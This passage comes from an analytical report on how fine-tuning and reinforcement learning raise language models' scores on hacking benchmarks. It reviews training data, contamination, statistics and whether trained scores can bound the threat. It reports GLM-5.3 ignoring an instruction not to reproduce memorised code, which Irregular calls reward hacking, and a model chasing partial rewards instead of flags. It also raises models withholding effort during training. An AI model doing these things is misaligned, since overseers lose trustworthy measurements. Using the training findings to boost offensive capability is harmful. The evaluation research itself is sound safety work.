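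When the model's memory is nearly full, the scaffold condenses the record of earlier work, and the exact size of the gain depends on the threshold for doing this. Yang and colleagues compared three thresholds. The trained model scored 58.1% with the best and 54.5% with the worst, which is still 24.9 points above the original model. The trained model may also have benefited from seeing the same method of condensing in its training examples.

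The trained model did better than the model it imitated. Its examples came from GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, which had written instructions on how to analyse vulnerabilities. On CyberGym, GLM-5.2 scored 43.3% with an hour per attempt and no instructions, and 46.5% with the instructions and only 15 minutes per attempt. Yang and colleagues trained their model only on trajectories that passed a check, so it did not learn from GLM-5.2's failures.

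*Feyospace-v1* (Li, W et al., 2026), by a seven-person team, reports an average CyberGym improvement of 23.76% across three open-weight models, but does not make clear whether this is in percentage points or a relative gain.

Training for defence has produced gains of a similar size to those on CTF challenges. In *CyberForge*, Lbath, Suri and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned three sizes of Google's Gemma 4 on trajectories from 1,034 flaws they had planted in real programs. All three models then scored between 3.3 and 14.7 points higher on SEC-bench, a set of 150 vulnerability-repair tasks.

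The experiment also compared different sources of training examples. The largest Gemma model, with 31 billion parameters, improved from 58.0% to 64.7% when it imitated its own successes, and to 72.7% when it imitated OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini. The source made little difference for the two smaller models. An evaluator who trains a model only on its own successes may therefore underestimate what an attacker could achieve with examples from a stronger model. However, imitating o3 did not improve gpt-oss, so using a stronger model's examples doesn't always help.

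### Models tuned by companies

Companies that build security models have more money and data than most academic groups, but their results are harder to use as estimates of how much training raises scores. The companies often change several things between models, or compare their model with competitors' models.

GLM-5.3, the successor to GLM-5.2, scored 84.5% on CyberGym, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). GLM-5.2 scored 43.3% in tests by Yang and colleagues, but different organisations ran the two tests, so the 41-point difference may not be an accurate measure of the improvement.

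Accounts of the training also differ. Axios reported that Z.ai trained the model specifically to find vulnerabilities by having it practise cyber tasks. KrASIA's *Z.ai says GLM-5.3 nears Anthropic in cyber defense as coding gains accelerate* reported that Z.ai described the skills as "emergent", appearing as it expanded reinforcement learning in software development. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* describes the same training method as for GLM-5.2, but with more numerous and varied practice environments. All three accounts could be true if some of those environments involved security. In that case, outsiders cannot tell how much of the improvement came from hacking practice and how much from general software work.

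The improvement did not appear on every test. In *GLM-5.3 delivers Opus 4.8-level cybersecurity results at a fraction of the cost*, the security company Semgrep asked models to find places where a program lets users reach other people's data. GLM-5.3 scored 23.8%, down from GLM-5.2's 26.8%, on a measure that combines how many reported flaws are real with how many real flaws the model finds. Semgrep cautioned that results on this task vary a lot between runs and that the drop might be chance.

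Other companies have trained models for narrower tasks:

- *Llama-3.1-FoundationAI-SecurityLLM-Reasoning-8B Technical Report* (2026) reports what reinforcement learning added to a model that had already gone through supervised fine-tuning. Scores on two tests of threat analysis rose from 69.5% to 75.3% and from 39.4% to 49.1%, while the score on a test of security knowledge fell from 80.6% to 78.2%. None of these tests requires the model to attack anything.
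- *Antares-350M* describes a model trained to find which files in a program contain a reported vulnerability. With only 350 million parameters, it outscored much larger general models, including GPT-5 Mini, although its own score was only 0.135 out of 1.
- Microsoft's *MAI Cyber 1 Flash Model Card* describes a version of the company's own coding model that Microsoft fine-tuned for defensive security work.
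- *XekRung Technical Report* (2026) describes a security model from Alibaba, which trained it in three stages, ending with reinforcement learning.

Antares shows that a small model can beat large ones on a single task after specialised training. The large models in the comparison had not had this training, so the result is not evidence that it would improve a large model by as much.

### The gains side by side

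The table gives models' scores on practical security tasks before and after training. "CTF average" means the share of all 323 challenges in InterCode CTF, NYU CTF and Cybench that a model solved. Because the scores are rounded, some gains differ by 0.1 from the difference between the two scores shown. Each model had one try per task unless otherwise noted in the table.

| Study and base model | Training | Test | Before → after | Gain in points | Relative gain | Held equal |
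|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhuo and colleagues (Cyber-Zero), Qwen3-32B | Imitation, 9,464 synthetic trajectories | InterCode CTF | 65.9% → 82.4% | 16.5 | 25% | Scaffold and attempts |
| Same | Same | NYU CTF | 4.7% → 13.5% | 8.8 | 187% | Scaffold and attempts |
| Same | Same | Cybench | 5.0% → 17.5% | 12.5 | 250% | Scaffold and attempts |
| Same | Same | CTF average | 22.0% → 33.4% | 11.4 | 52% | Scaffold and attempts |
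| Cyber-Zero, Qwen3-14B | Same | CTF average | 20.1% → 29.1% | 9.0 | 45% | Scaffold and attempts |
| Cyber-Zero, Qwen3-8B | Same | CTF average | 13.3% → 23.2% | 9.9 | 74% | Scaffold and attempts |
| Cyber-Zero, Qwen2.5 32B | Same | CTF average | 23.2% → 27.9% | 4.6 | 20% | Scaffold and attempts |
| Cyber-Zero, Qwen2.5 14B | Same | CTF average | 14.9% → 25.7% | 10.8 | 72% | Scaffold and attempts |
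| Cyber-Zero, Qwen2.5 7B | Same | CTF average | 10.8% → 16.8% | 6.0 | 56% | Scaffold and attempts |
| Cyber-Zero, SWE-agent-LM 32B | Same | CTF average | 12.7% → 26.3% | 13.6 | 107% | Scaffold and attempts |
| Cyber-Zero, SWE-agent-LM 7B | Same | CTF average | 0% → 16.7% | 16.7 | Undefined | Scaffold and attempts |
| Zhuo and colleagues (CTF-Dojo), Qwen3-32B | Imitation, 486 verified successes | CTF average | 22.0% → 31.9% | 9.9 | 45% | Scaffold; attempts unclear |
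| CTF-Dojo, Qwen3-14B | Same | CTF average | 20.1% → 25.7% | 5.6 | 28% | Scaffold; attempts unclear |
| CTF-Dojo, Qwen3-8B | Same | CTF average | 13.3% → 18.9% | 5.6 | 42% | Scaffold; attempts unclear |
| Muzsai and colleagues, Llama-3.1-8B | Reinforcement learning, easy puzzles from a set of 5,000, three versions | Own cryptography puzzles, eight tries | 10% or 35% → 88% to 90% | 78 to 80, or 53 to 55 | 780% to 800%, or 151% to 157% | Scaffold and attempts; puzzles unclear |
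| Same | Same | picoCTF, eight tries | 7% → 8% to 18% | 1 to 11 | 14% to 157% | Scaffold and attempts |
| Bradway and colleagues, Qwen3-8B | Reinforcement learning, 40 rounds | Own held-out tasks | 11.6% → 27.6% | 16.0 | 138% | Scaffold and attempts |
| Same | Same | InterCode CTF | 23% → 32% | 9 | 39% | Scaffold and attempts |
| Same | Imitation of 492 successes, then reinforcement learning | Own held-out tasks | 11.6% → 43.6% | 32.0 | 276% | Scaffold and attempts |
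| Same | Same | InterCode CTF | 23% → 23% | 0 | 0% | Scaffold and attempts |
| Normann and colleagues, small model | Imitation, then reinforcement learning | Gaining administrator rights on Linux | 40.8% → 93.3% | 52.5 | 129% | Test |
| Yang and colleagues, Qwen 3.5 397B | Imitation of verified trajectories | CyberGym | 29.6% → 58.1% | 28.5 | 96% | Scaffold and attempts |
| Lbath and colleagues, Gemma 4 31B | Imitation, from 1,034 planted flaws | SEC-bench (repair) | 58.0% → 72.7% | 14.7 | 25% | Scaffold |
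| Same, Gemma 4 12B | Same | SEC-bench (repair) | 8.7% → 16.7% | 8.0 | 92% | Scaffold |
| Same, Gemma 4 E4B | Same | SEC-bench (repair) | 6.0% → 10.7% | 4.7 | 78% | Scaffold |

Scores from different studies are not comparable, even when the model and the test have the same names. Before any training, Qwen3-8B scored 41.8% on InterCode CTF in *Cyber-Zero* but only 23% in *unix-ctf*. After training, the best version in *unix-ctf* reached 32%, about 10 points below the untrained model in *Cyber-Zero*. The two studies used different scaffolds and slightly different sets of challenges, and *Cyber-Zero* allowed 40 exchanges while *unix-ctf* allowed 20.

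Claude 3.7 Sonnet's results on Cybench vary in the same way. It scored 30.0% in tests by Zhuo and colleagues, but 15.0% in tests by Kong and colleagues, who allowed three attempts but only 15 exchanges in each. Differences in the test set-up can therefore be as large as the gains from training, so it is only safe to compare two versions of a model within the same study.

### What separates large gains from small ones

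A low starting score doesn't reliably predict a large gain. The three Qwen3 models in *Cyber-Zero* started between 13.3% and 22.0% and gained between 9 and 11.4 points. Qwen2.5 32B started at almost the same level as Qwen3-32B and was trained to imitate the same examples, but gained less than half as much. In *CyberForge*, the strongest of the three models gained the most points. Newer or larger models may be better at learning from examples, which would partly offset having less left to learn.

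OpenAI attributed its small gain to the extensive training gpt-oss had already received as an agent. *Cyber-Zero* partly tests this idea because two of its models, the SWE-agent-LMs, had already been trained as software engineering agents. The smaller one scored zero on every hacking test because it failed to follow basic instructions, which Zhuo and colleagues attribute to overfitting to software tasks. The larger one, a 32B model, scored 12.7%, well below the 23.2% of Qwen2.5 32B. Hacking training raised their scores to 26.3% and 27.9% respectively. Most of the larger SWE-agent-LM's 13.6-point gain therefore only brought it up to Qwen2.5 32B's score before hacking training.

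These results show that narrow agent training can fail to transfer to hacking, although Z.ai's account of GLM-5.3 might suggest otherwise. They don't refute OpenAI's explanation, because gpt-oss and GLM-5.3 had much broader training than the SWE-agent-LMs. Llama-3.1-8B fits that explanation well. Before its training, it often wrote working code but made up an answer without waiting for the code to run. Correcting such a basic mistake can raise a score a lot, but a model with good agent training no longer makes it.

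Training removed about 40% of Qwen 3.5's failures on CyberGym, even though Qwen 3.5 is a large, recent general model. This result is harder to reconcile with the view that modern models have little left to gain. OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber started from a much stronger general model, and training removed 21% of the failures on the same benchmark. Prior training probably reduces the gain from further training, but it doesn't reliably reduce it to almost nothing.

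The amount of training data matters most when there is very little of it. Training with a tenth of the Cyber-Zero challenges lowered Qwen3-14B's score on InterCode CTF from 60.4% to 58.2%, while training with all of them raised it to 73.6%. In the CTF-Dojo experiment, training on 100 trajectories also slightly lowered Qwen3-14B's score across the three tests, while training on 486 raised it by 5.6 points.

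More data eventually brings smaller returns. Zhuo and colleagues found that Qwen3-32B's score rose almost in a straight line up to 486 trajectories. Training on 9,464 trajectories added 11.4 points, whereas the earlier rate would have added 193, more than the 100-point scale allows. The two sets of trajectories differed in quality, so the comparison can't show exactly where the returns began to fall.

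Wei and colleagues saw no clear benefit from self-training on 33 successes, but a lack of data may not be the main reason. They used Qwen2.5-Coder 32B, and the CTF-Dojo paper lists the same starting scores for that model as *Cyber-Zero* does for Qwen2.5 32B. If the two are the same model, even training on 9,464 trajectories raised its InterCode CTF score by only 3.3 points. The number of challenges doesn't explain the gpt-oss result either, because OpenAI trained on 264 challenges, about as many as the 274 that produced the CTF-Dojo trajectories.

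Training removes a smaller share of a model's failures on harder tests. In *Cyber-Zero*, it removed 48% of Qwen3-32B's failures on the high-school challenges, 9% on the university ones and 13% on the professional ones. Relative to the model's scores before training, the gains were 25%, 187% and 250%, which look larger on the harder challenges because the model had solved so few of them. OpenAI's final CTF test used only professional-level challenges, so part of the difference between the gpt-oss and academic results may come from the difficulty of the test.

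The gains look much smaller when compared with the best untrained model an attacker could download. Neither *Cyber-Zero* nor *CyberFactory* describes training the strongest open-weight model in the same set of tests:

| Test | Original model | Trained model | Best untrained open-weight model tested | Trained model's lead over it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CTF average | Qwen3-32B, 22.0% | 33.4% | DeepSeek-V3-0324, 30.3% | 3.1 points |
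| CyberGym | Qwen 3.5, 29.6% | 58.1% | Kimi K2.7, 51.7% | 6.4 points |

An attacker could therefore have got most of the improvement by switching to a better model. An estimate of the upper limit depends on how much the same training would have added to DeepSeek-V3-0324 or Kimi K2.7. The academic results don't show this, but the gpt-oss experiment, which started from a strong model for its time, suggests that the gain could be much less than 11 or 28 points.

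General models are also improving without specialised training by outsiders. *Analysis of Local Open-Weight LLM Agents on Vulnerability-Reproduction Tasks* (2026) reports that newer generations generally did better when twelve configurations of locally run models were tested on ten CyberGym tasks. The models found the vulnerable function and the missing check, but failed while building the exact input or did not learn from rejected attempts. Training with a verifier gives a model practice at both, so it might help even the newer models, though each new generation may need it less.

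## Whether the gains are hacking skill or practice at the test

A model can score higher after training without becoming better at hacking. It may have seen some of the answers, learned to write answers in the required format, or found a way to pass the verifier without doing the task. The researchers may also have picked the version that happened to do best on the test. Sceptics can therefore accept every published gain and still argue that much of it comes from practice at the test.

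### Overlap between training and test tasks

CTF players often publish their solutions after a contest, and archives collect the puzzles, so the same challenge can end up in both the training tasks and the benchmark. Zhuo and colleagues took the CTF-Dojo training challenges from an archive of 50 competitions held between 2011 and 2025, a period that includes the contests behind NYU CTF and Cybench. They found three challenges that were also in their tests and removed them by hand. They also varied details such as port numbers and file locations between attempts so that the model would not rely on them.

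Removing exact copies of test tasks from the training data isn't enough, because a search for matching text misses reworded tasks, as *BAITBENCH* (2026) notes in a review of earlier research. *Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence* (2026) describes a more thorough check of 1,535 training tasks and 3,251 test items, which looks for identical passages, near-duplicates and tasks with similar meanings.

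Even a thorough check for overlap between training and test tasks has to define how similar two tasks can be before they count as overlapping. Two challenges may contain the same type of weakness in different programs, and recognising a familiar weakness in a new place is a real hacking skill. Normann and colleagues kept the benchmark's passwords, file paths and vulnerable programs out of their training tasks, but 10 of the 12 test scenarios involved types of weakness that the model had practised. They deliberately gave the model no practice with one type, which involves Docker, a tool for running software in isolated containers.

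All of the trained model's failures were on the Docker scenario. It had ten runs at each scenario, so its 93.3% success rate means it succeeded in all 110 runs on the other scenarios and in only 2 of 10 on Docker. This suggests that the overall score reflects the model's ability on types of weakness it had practised more than its ability on unfamiliar ones, though one scenario can't show how well the training transfers to new weaknesses in general.

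### Learning the format of the answers

Many tests count a correct flag only if the model writes it in a particular format. The small Llama model used by Muzsai and colleagues followed the required format in about 40% of its attempts before training and nearly 80% early in training. If following the format were unrelated to solving the puzzle, this improvement alone would have doubled the success rate from 10% to 20%, which is half of the observed rise to 30%. However, the success rate kept rising throughout training, so the model probably learned more than the format.

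The same group reports that one trained version improved from 4% to 19% on a multiple-choice cryptography test, with eight tries per question, and treats this as evidence of transferable problem-solving. Each question had four to eight options. If only one was correct, random guessing would find it within eight tries on at least 66% of questions. Both scores are far below that, which suggests that something other than a lack of cryptographic knowledge was lowering them. The training may have partly fixed that problem.

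### How practice changes comparisons between models

Practising the kind of task in a test can change which model looks better, even when the training data doesn't overlap with the test. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025) call this "training on the test task" in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*. They don't consider it cheating, unlike training on the test's own questions.

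Researchers compared 56 models on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, and GSM8K, a set of mathematics problems. Among models that used the same amount of computing power in initial training, those trained after November 2023 scored about 7 points higher than older ones on MMLU and 19 points higher on GSM8K. After the researchers fine-tuned every model on the same practice material for each test, the gap shrank to about half a point on both. The older models gained much more from the practice than the newer ones, presumably because the newer models' developers had already given them similar material.

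To check this explanation, Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues made fine-tuned copies of the older models. The copies led the originals by 9 points on MMLU and 22 on GSM8K, much like the gap between newer and older models. When the researchers gave the copies and the originals the same further practice, that lead almost disappeared too.

The format of the questions also mattered. On two other tests, newer and older models did about equally well when the researchers scored them by which answer they gave the highest probability. When the researchers rewrote the same questions as multiple choice, the newer models led by 11 to 12 points, so they had become better at the multiple-choice format but had not necessarily gained knowledge.

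This pattern fits OpenAI's explanation of why gpt-oss gained so little from hacking practice. It also means that comparing one group's trained model with another group's untrained model can be misleading. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues recommend giving all models the same practice before comparing them. Their tests used questions and short problems, so the effect could be larger or smaller on hacking tasks that take hundreds of steps.

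### Choosing the best version on the test

Researchers usually save several versions of a model during training. If they choose the one with the highest score on the final test, they also select for luck. Suppose that ten versions all have a true success rate of 20% and each attempts 40 tasks once. If their results are independent, the best of them will solve 12 tasks on average, or 30%. The researchers would then report a gain of 10 percentage points even though training had not improved the model. In practice, versions from the same run resemble each other, which reduces the error but doesn't remove it.

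This can happen even if no test question enters the training data, because the scores themselves carry information about the test. *BAITBENCH* therefore counts repeated use of the same held-out set as a form of contamination. The solution is to make such choices on separate tasks. OpenAI used Cybench for this, while Normann and colleagues used generated practice scenarios and ran the benchmark only for the final evaluation.

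### Correct answers that break the rules

A model can also give the right answer in a way that defeats the purpose of the test. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes examples that Irregular found when it evaluated GLM-5.3 in October 2026. In one test, the model had to find flaws deliberately added to open-source code. Code the model had memorised contributed to about 80% of the successful runs examined, according to a review of the transcripts. A model that remembers the original code can look for what has changed instead of working out what is unsafe.

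The 80% figure doesn't mean the model would have failed all of those runs without its memory. In some, the memorised code gave the model an early clue, while in others it only supported a finding the model had already made. The instructions for this test didn't forbid using memorised code.

In a separate test, Irregular explicitly told GLM-5.3 not to write out code from memory. The model repeatedly did so anyway, word for word, and used the code to reach correct answers. A verifier that checked only the answers would have passed these runs. Irregular considers this a form of reward hacking, in which a model gets the expected result by bypassing a rule the test depends on. According to Pogorelec, the company warns that rewarding such answers in training could teach a model to break instructions more often.

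Even without internet access, a model can use whatever it memorised in training. Z.ai's notes on its own tests in *GLM-5.3* describe a list of permitted websites to prevent cheating on ExploitBench, but this only stops a model from looking up a solution. Irregular has seen closed models use memorised code too.

Reinforcement learning can also teach a model new shortcuts. Muzsai and colleagues gave their model smaller rewards for using the right format and running code without errors. When they trained it on harder puzzles, which it rarely solved, it tended to pursue those smaller rewards instead of the flag. Verifiers can also be wrong by accident. According to *MiMo-V2.6*, an unrelated difference between the faulty and repaired versions of a program can change the verdict in bug-triggering tasks.

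Yan points out in *Patterns for Building Cybersecurity Evals* that most hacking benchmarks judge the outcome rather than the method. He suggests adding automated reviews of transcripts to confirm that the model exploited the vulnerability. In a training study, the evaluator should review successes from both before and after training. Suppose a model's score rises from 20% to 30%, but shortcuts account for 5% of the successes before training and 30% of those after. Without the shortcuts, the scores are 19% and 21%, and the gain falls from 10 points to 2.

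### When an attacker would practise too

Supporters of training can reasonably answer some of these objections by pointing out that attackers would practise too. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues compare task-specific training with preparing for the 1968 Olympics in Mexico City, 2,340 metres above sea level. Runners who had trained at altitude were better prepared, and the organisers did not ban such training. But altitude training helped because the races took place at altitude. A hacking test is only a stand-in for a real attack, so practising for it helps an attacker only if the gains carry over to real attacks.

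| What raised the score | Would it help in a real attack? |
|---|---|
| Using the scaffold's tools correctly | Yes, if the attacker uses the same scaffold or trains the model on their own |
| Recognising common types of weakness | Yes, on targets that have them |
| Practising on a close copy of the target | Yes, on that target |
| Remembering answers to published puzzles | Rarely |
| Exploiting a faulty verifier | No |
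| Choosing the luckiest version | No |

Memorised open-source code helps a model with only some attacks. If a flaw has been planted in the target, the model can find it by comparing the target with the clean version it memorised. The comparison reveals nothing if a real program has always contained the flaw, because the memorised code contains it too. But if the model memorised a repaired version and the target still runs an old one, the difference could show an attacker where the vulnerability is.

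The reply is also weaker if a better prompt could have produced the same improvement. An attacker would correct a model's formatting mistakes, but so would a careful evaluator. In that case, the higher score is a fair estimate of what the attacker could do, but the training gain overstates what retraining adds.

### How many tasks and attempts a test needs

Even a perfectly clean test can mislead if it is too small. Take a model that solves 8 of 40 tasks before training and 12 after, with one attempt at each. If the two scores are independent, the 95% margin of the difference is

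1.96 × √(0.2 × 0.8/40 + 0.3 × 0.7/40) = 0.19

With a margin of 19 points, the true effect could plausibly be anywhere from a 9-point loss to a 29-point gain, so the evaluator can't tell the 10-point gain from chance. An evaluator would need about 290 tasks to have an 80% chance of detecting a true rise from 20% to 30% this way.

Comparing the models task by task makes better use of the same data, because both face the same easy and hard tasks. But with one attempt per task, this may still not be enough to show that training had an effect. In the clearest case, the trained model solves the same eight tasks as the original model and four more. If training had no effect, each of those four differences would be equally likely to favor either model, so all four would favor the same model one time in eight.

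Repeated attempts help by reducing luck. For a task-by-task comparison with n tasks and k attempts per model at each task, the 95% margin is approximately

1.96 × √(V/n + L/(nk))

where V measures how much the true gain varies between tasks, and L is the variance caused by luck in single attempts, averaged over the tasks and added up for the two models.

Suppose the original model succeeds on 60% of attempts at ten of the tasks, 20% at another ten, and none at the remaining twenty. Training raises the success rate by 20 percentage points on each of the first twenty tasks and doesn't change it on the rest. The true scores are again 20% before training and 30% after, V is 0.01, and L is 0.2.

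| Attempts per task | 95% margin if the scores are treated as independent | 95% margin if compared task by task |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18.9 points | 14.2 points |
| 10 | 13.5 points | 5.4 points |

The 10-point gain is clearly distinguishable from zero only with both repeated attempts and task-by-task comparison. Further attempts help less, because they reduce only the part of the margin of error that comes from luck. Even with unlimited attempts, the margin in this example would still be about 3 points.

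The evaluator also has to record which task each attempt belongs to. Schröder (2026), in *Continuous Learning from Executable Environments*, trained models over several rounds to edit files but recorded only which attempts succeeded, so he could not run the statistical tests he had planned. This left some of his main questions unanswered.

None of this measures random variation between training runs. Two runs on the same examples can produce slightly different models, so an evaluator should ideally train more than one copy.

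### Controls and independent tests

Training a second copy of the model on unrelated agent tasks, such as ordinary software work, can show how much of a gain is specific to hacking. Suppose the original model scores 20%, the copy trained on unrelated tasks 26%, and the copy trained on hacking 34%. About 6 of the 14 points come from general practice as an agent and 8 from the hacking training. An attacker would benefit from all 14, but a model that its developer had already trained well as an agent might not gain the 6.

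The effect of unrelated training is hard to predict. Li and colleagues compared related versions of models on three sets of CTF challenges and found that further training in coding sometimes made them much worse and sometimes clearly better, depending on whether the examples taught the security reasoning that the challenges required.

Schröder used a stricter control to find out what his model had learned. He trained one copy on correct pairs of requests and solutions for editing files, and another on the same material with the requests swapped between tasks. On an independent exam, models trained on the correct pairs succeeded in up to 3.5% of attempts, while the control never did, so seeing the editor's commands was not enough to succeed. An evaluator could build the same control for hacking by swapping the task descriptions between trajectories.

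The choice of test matters as much as the control. *GDPevo* (2026), in its advice on testing whether agents learn from experience, warns that an improvement may only show that the model is reusing a template if the training tasks demonstrate the test's exact procedure. A lack of improvement doesn't show that the model can't learn if the test has nothing in common with the training. An evaluator can avoid relying on either extreme by using held-out tasks from the same source, challenges from later competitions, and a different kind of test such as a cyber range.

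Live competitions are a good source of new challenges. Reworr, Petrov and Volkov (2025), in *GPT-5 at CTFs*, entered OpenAI's GPT-5 in elite contests. In one of the hardest of the year, the model came 25th, ahead of 93% of the human competitors. It could not have memorised published solutions, because nobody had yet solved the puzzles. In a training study, both the original and the trained model should attempt the new challenges, preferably before solutions appear online. Zhuo and colleagues have proposed a benchmark that continually adds challenges from active competitions, which would also help with small sample sizes.

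### Whether CTF training carries over to realistic attacks

There is reasonable evidence that training on some CTF challenges improves performance on others. *Cyber-Zero* raised its best model's score on all three benchmarks, even though the training data excluded the competitions used in those benchmarks. But gains often shrink when the test differs more from the training. Muzsai and colleagues' cryptography training helped far less on picoCTF than on their own puzzles, although files the agent could not handle well limited the possible gain on picoCTF.

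Schröder measured a similar drop outside hacking. In the first round of a multi-round experiment, the gain on an independent exam was a tenth to a fifth of the gain on new tasks from the same generator as the training material. If hacking training behaved the same way, a model that gained 10 points on held-out tasks would gain 1 to 2 points on an independent test. His models were small and the tasks involved editing files, so the ratio may differ for hacking, but the result shows why an evaluator shouldn't assume that a gain on held-out tasks carries over in full to independent tests.

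The evidence from cyber ranges is thinner. OpenAI's ranges were too hard to reveal any small gain from gpt-oss's CTF training. Comparisons between models suggest that skill on short tasks is not enough to complete long attacks. Irregular's *Assessing GLM-5.2 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* (2026) found that GLM-5.2 showed technical depth comparable to leading closed models on limited tasks but completed none of the long attack scenarios. Its main weakness was sustaining a long chain of dependent steps. AISI also found GLM-5.2 closer to the best closed models on narrow tasks than on AISI's cyber range.

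GLM-5.3 then completed 3 of Irregular's 13 scenarios at least once, the best result the company had recorded for an open-weight model. The improvement could mean that training carries over to long attacks, but outsiders can't tell how much of it came from hacking practice, as with the model's benchmark scores. GPT-6 Astra completed nine of ten scenarios in a similar test, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026).

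GLM-5.3 looks stronger on attacks against real software. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) found in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that it could build complete working exploits by itself. AsiaOne reports that it did so in 12% of attempts in Anthropic's tests, compared with 14% for Mythos. Its high benchmark scores are therefore unlikely to come only from practice at the tests.

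Unpublished vulnerabilities provide an even better check, because a model can't have memorised them. The blog post *chinese models are sometimes better even if distilled* describes a private test in which models had to rediscover and exploit flaws that the testers had found themselves, including one that allowed account takeovers at a large American bank. GLM-5.1, an earlier Z.ai model, did better than Anthropic's Opus 4.6. This suggests that GLM-5.1's strength on public benchmarks was not just memorisation, but the test compared two finished models and didn't isolate the effect of hacking training.

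A direct test would be to train a capable open-weight model on CTF challenges and run it on a range before and after training. Kimi K3 would be suitable because it already gets about halfway through the range "The Last Ones" on average, which leaves room for its score to rise or fall.

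## Whether a trained score can count as an upper bound

Supporters and sceptics of training disagree on a third point, whether a trained score can serve as a ceiling. The score can be too high because the model has practised at the test, or too low because someone else may later train the model better than the evaluator did. Wallace and colleagues offer their results for gpt-oss as an estimate of the worst case, but they measured how far one team got with one collection of tasks.

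### What turns a lower bound into a ceiling

A training run tests only one of the many combinations of prompts, tools, attempts and training an attacker could use, so a trained score is still a lower bound. If a model scores 20% with prompting and 31% after training, an attacker could reach at least 31%, and possibly 45%.

Treating the 31% as a ceiling assumes that the evaluator had at least as much data, skill, computing power and time as any attacker will have, and used them about as well. If the evaluator clearly had more of all four, the trained score might be higher than the attacker could reach. When the evaluator is a large AI developer, the assumption is most plausible for skill and computing power. It is least plausible for time, because a developer has weeks or months before a release, while people who download the weights can work on them for years.

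*Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) sets out how a developer could argue that a model is not capable enough at hacking to be dangerous. Part of the argument is that the evaluators did not underestimate the model, and the effort needed to support this claim depends on the attacker. For the most sophisticated attackers, evaluators should improve the prompts, tools and fine-tuning over several rounds, until they see no more easily fixed failures and further work brings little improvement.

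Goemans and colleagues also list ways the claim could be false. A state might have a private collection of vulnerabilities that gives it better training examples than the evaluator's. Fine-tuning can fail because the examples don't suit the model, even though the model could have found a different strategy by itself. A model might also withhold effort during training, which would make its trained score understate its ability.

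Evaluators can still use the assumption. *Declare and Justify* (2024) lists adequate elicitation among the assumptions that evaluators should state and justify. For example, a developer could write that it expects no criminal group to beat its trained score within a year, and give its reasons, which outsiders could then dispute.

Attackers who are no better than the evaluator can still beat the trained score because there are many of them. Suppose the evaluator and 20 outside groups are equally good at training, so their results differ only by luck. The evaluator then has a 1 in 21 chance of getting the highest score. If the results follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 3 points, the best of the 20 outside groups will on average score about 5.6 points above the mean.

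### Tasks the model never solves

A training run can also fail to raise a score because the model had nothing to learn from, since with a pass-or-fail reward a group of attempts that all fail teaches it nothing. If each attempt succeeds 1% of the time, the chance that a group of 16 contains at least one success is

1 − 0.99¹⁶ ≈ 15%

The other 85% of groups are wasted. The same happens at the other extreme, where almost every attempt succeeds:

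| Success rate per attempt | Chance that 16 attempts include both a success and a failure |
|---|---|
| 0% | 0% |
| 0.1% | 1.6% |
| 1% | 15% |
| 10% | 81% |
| 50% | Almost 100% |
| 99% | 15% |

*Rollout Pass-Rate Control* (2026) reports that the learning signal is strongest when the model succeeds about half the time. One of its measures is the number of success-failure pairs in a group of attempts. A group of 16 has 64 such pairs if eight attempts succeed, but only 15 if one does.

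*What Broke & Why* (2026) describes a run in which the reward stayed at exactly zero for 156 steps. The software worked correctly, but the researchers had picked a task that the model could not do at all. They fixed the problem by switching to an easier task and raising the difficulty gradually.

An evaluator who saw only the scores before and after such a run might conclude that training could not improve the model. Evaluators should therefore report how many practice tasks the model solved at least once. Attackers face the same barrier, but they may find a way around it that the evaluator did not try.

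Starting with easier tasks has good support. In *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?*, Prakash and Buvanesh (2025) gave a model a search puzzle that it could not solve at first. Methods that reward intermediate progress, encourage varied attempts or work out which steps deserve credit did not help. When they added easier puzzles to the training set, the model eventually solved the hard one, with no change to the training algorithm.

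The evidence on partial credit is more mixed. *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025) describes programming problems that a model never solved, however many attempts the researchers sampled. Rewarding the model only for the share of tests its program passed soon stopped helping, but starting with that reward and then switching to a pass-or-fail one raised its success rate by nearly 100 percentage points.

In *Exploring Pass-Rate Reward in Reinforcement Learning for Code Generation* (2026), partial credit sped up early learning but did not improve final performance. A model trained with partial credit and one trained with pass-or-fail rewards got the same result on 97% of 3,521 training tasks. Partial credit may matter most when the model can't yet earn a full reward but can make progress towards one, so it suits cyber ranges, which have many steps, better than CTF challenges.

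The third remedy is to have the model imitate successful examples first, as Normann and colleagues did, but this requires a person or a stronger model that can already do the task.

### Whether reinforcement learning adds ability

When reinforcement learning raises a score, researchers disagree about whether it has taught the model to solve new problems or made it more reliable at problems it could already solve occasionally. If the second view is right, an evaluator could get close to the upper limit by giving the original model many attempts at each problem.

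*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) makes the best-known case for the second view. It compared models before and after reinforcement learning on mathematics, programming and visual reasoning, using pass@k with large values of k. The trained models did better with one attempt, but the original models caught up and then overtook them when given tens or hundreds of attempts. On one mathematics benchmark, an original model with 32 billion parameters led its trained version by about 9 percentage points at 128 attempts.

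Whether the original or the trained model scores higher can depend on how many attempts each gets. Suppose the original model succeeds 10% of the time on each of 60 tasks out of 100 and never solves the other 40. After training, it succeeds half the time on 45 of those 60 tasks but no longer solves the other 15.

| Attempts per task | Original model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6% | 22.5% |
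| 10 | 39% | 45% |
| 100 | 60% | 45% |

Yue and colleagues saw both effects during a single training run. The model's single-attempt success rate on its training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while the share it could solve in 256 attempts fell. They also read the original models' reasoning behind correct answers to some of the hardest problems, to check that the models weren't just guessing. Most of these problems had at least one solution with valid reasoning.

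In the main reply, ProRL (2025), Liu and colleagues argue that longer reinforcement learning can make a model solve some problems that the original model missed even with extensive sampling, according to *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* (2026). Yue and colleagues had left this possibility open. They wrote that new abilities might come from longer training or from repeated interaction with an environment, which is how hacking agents work.

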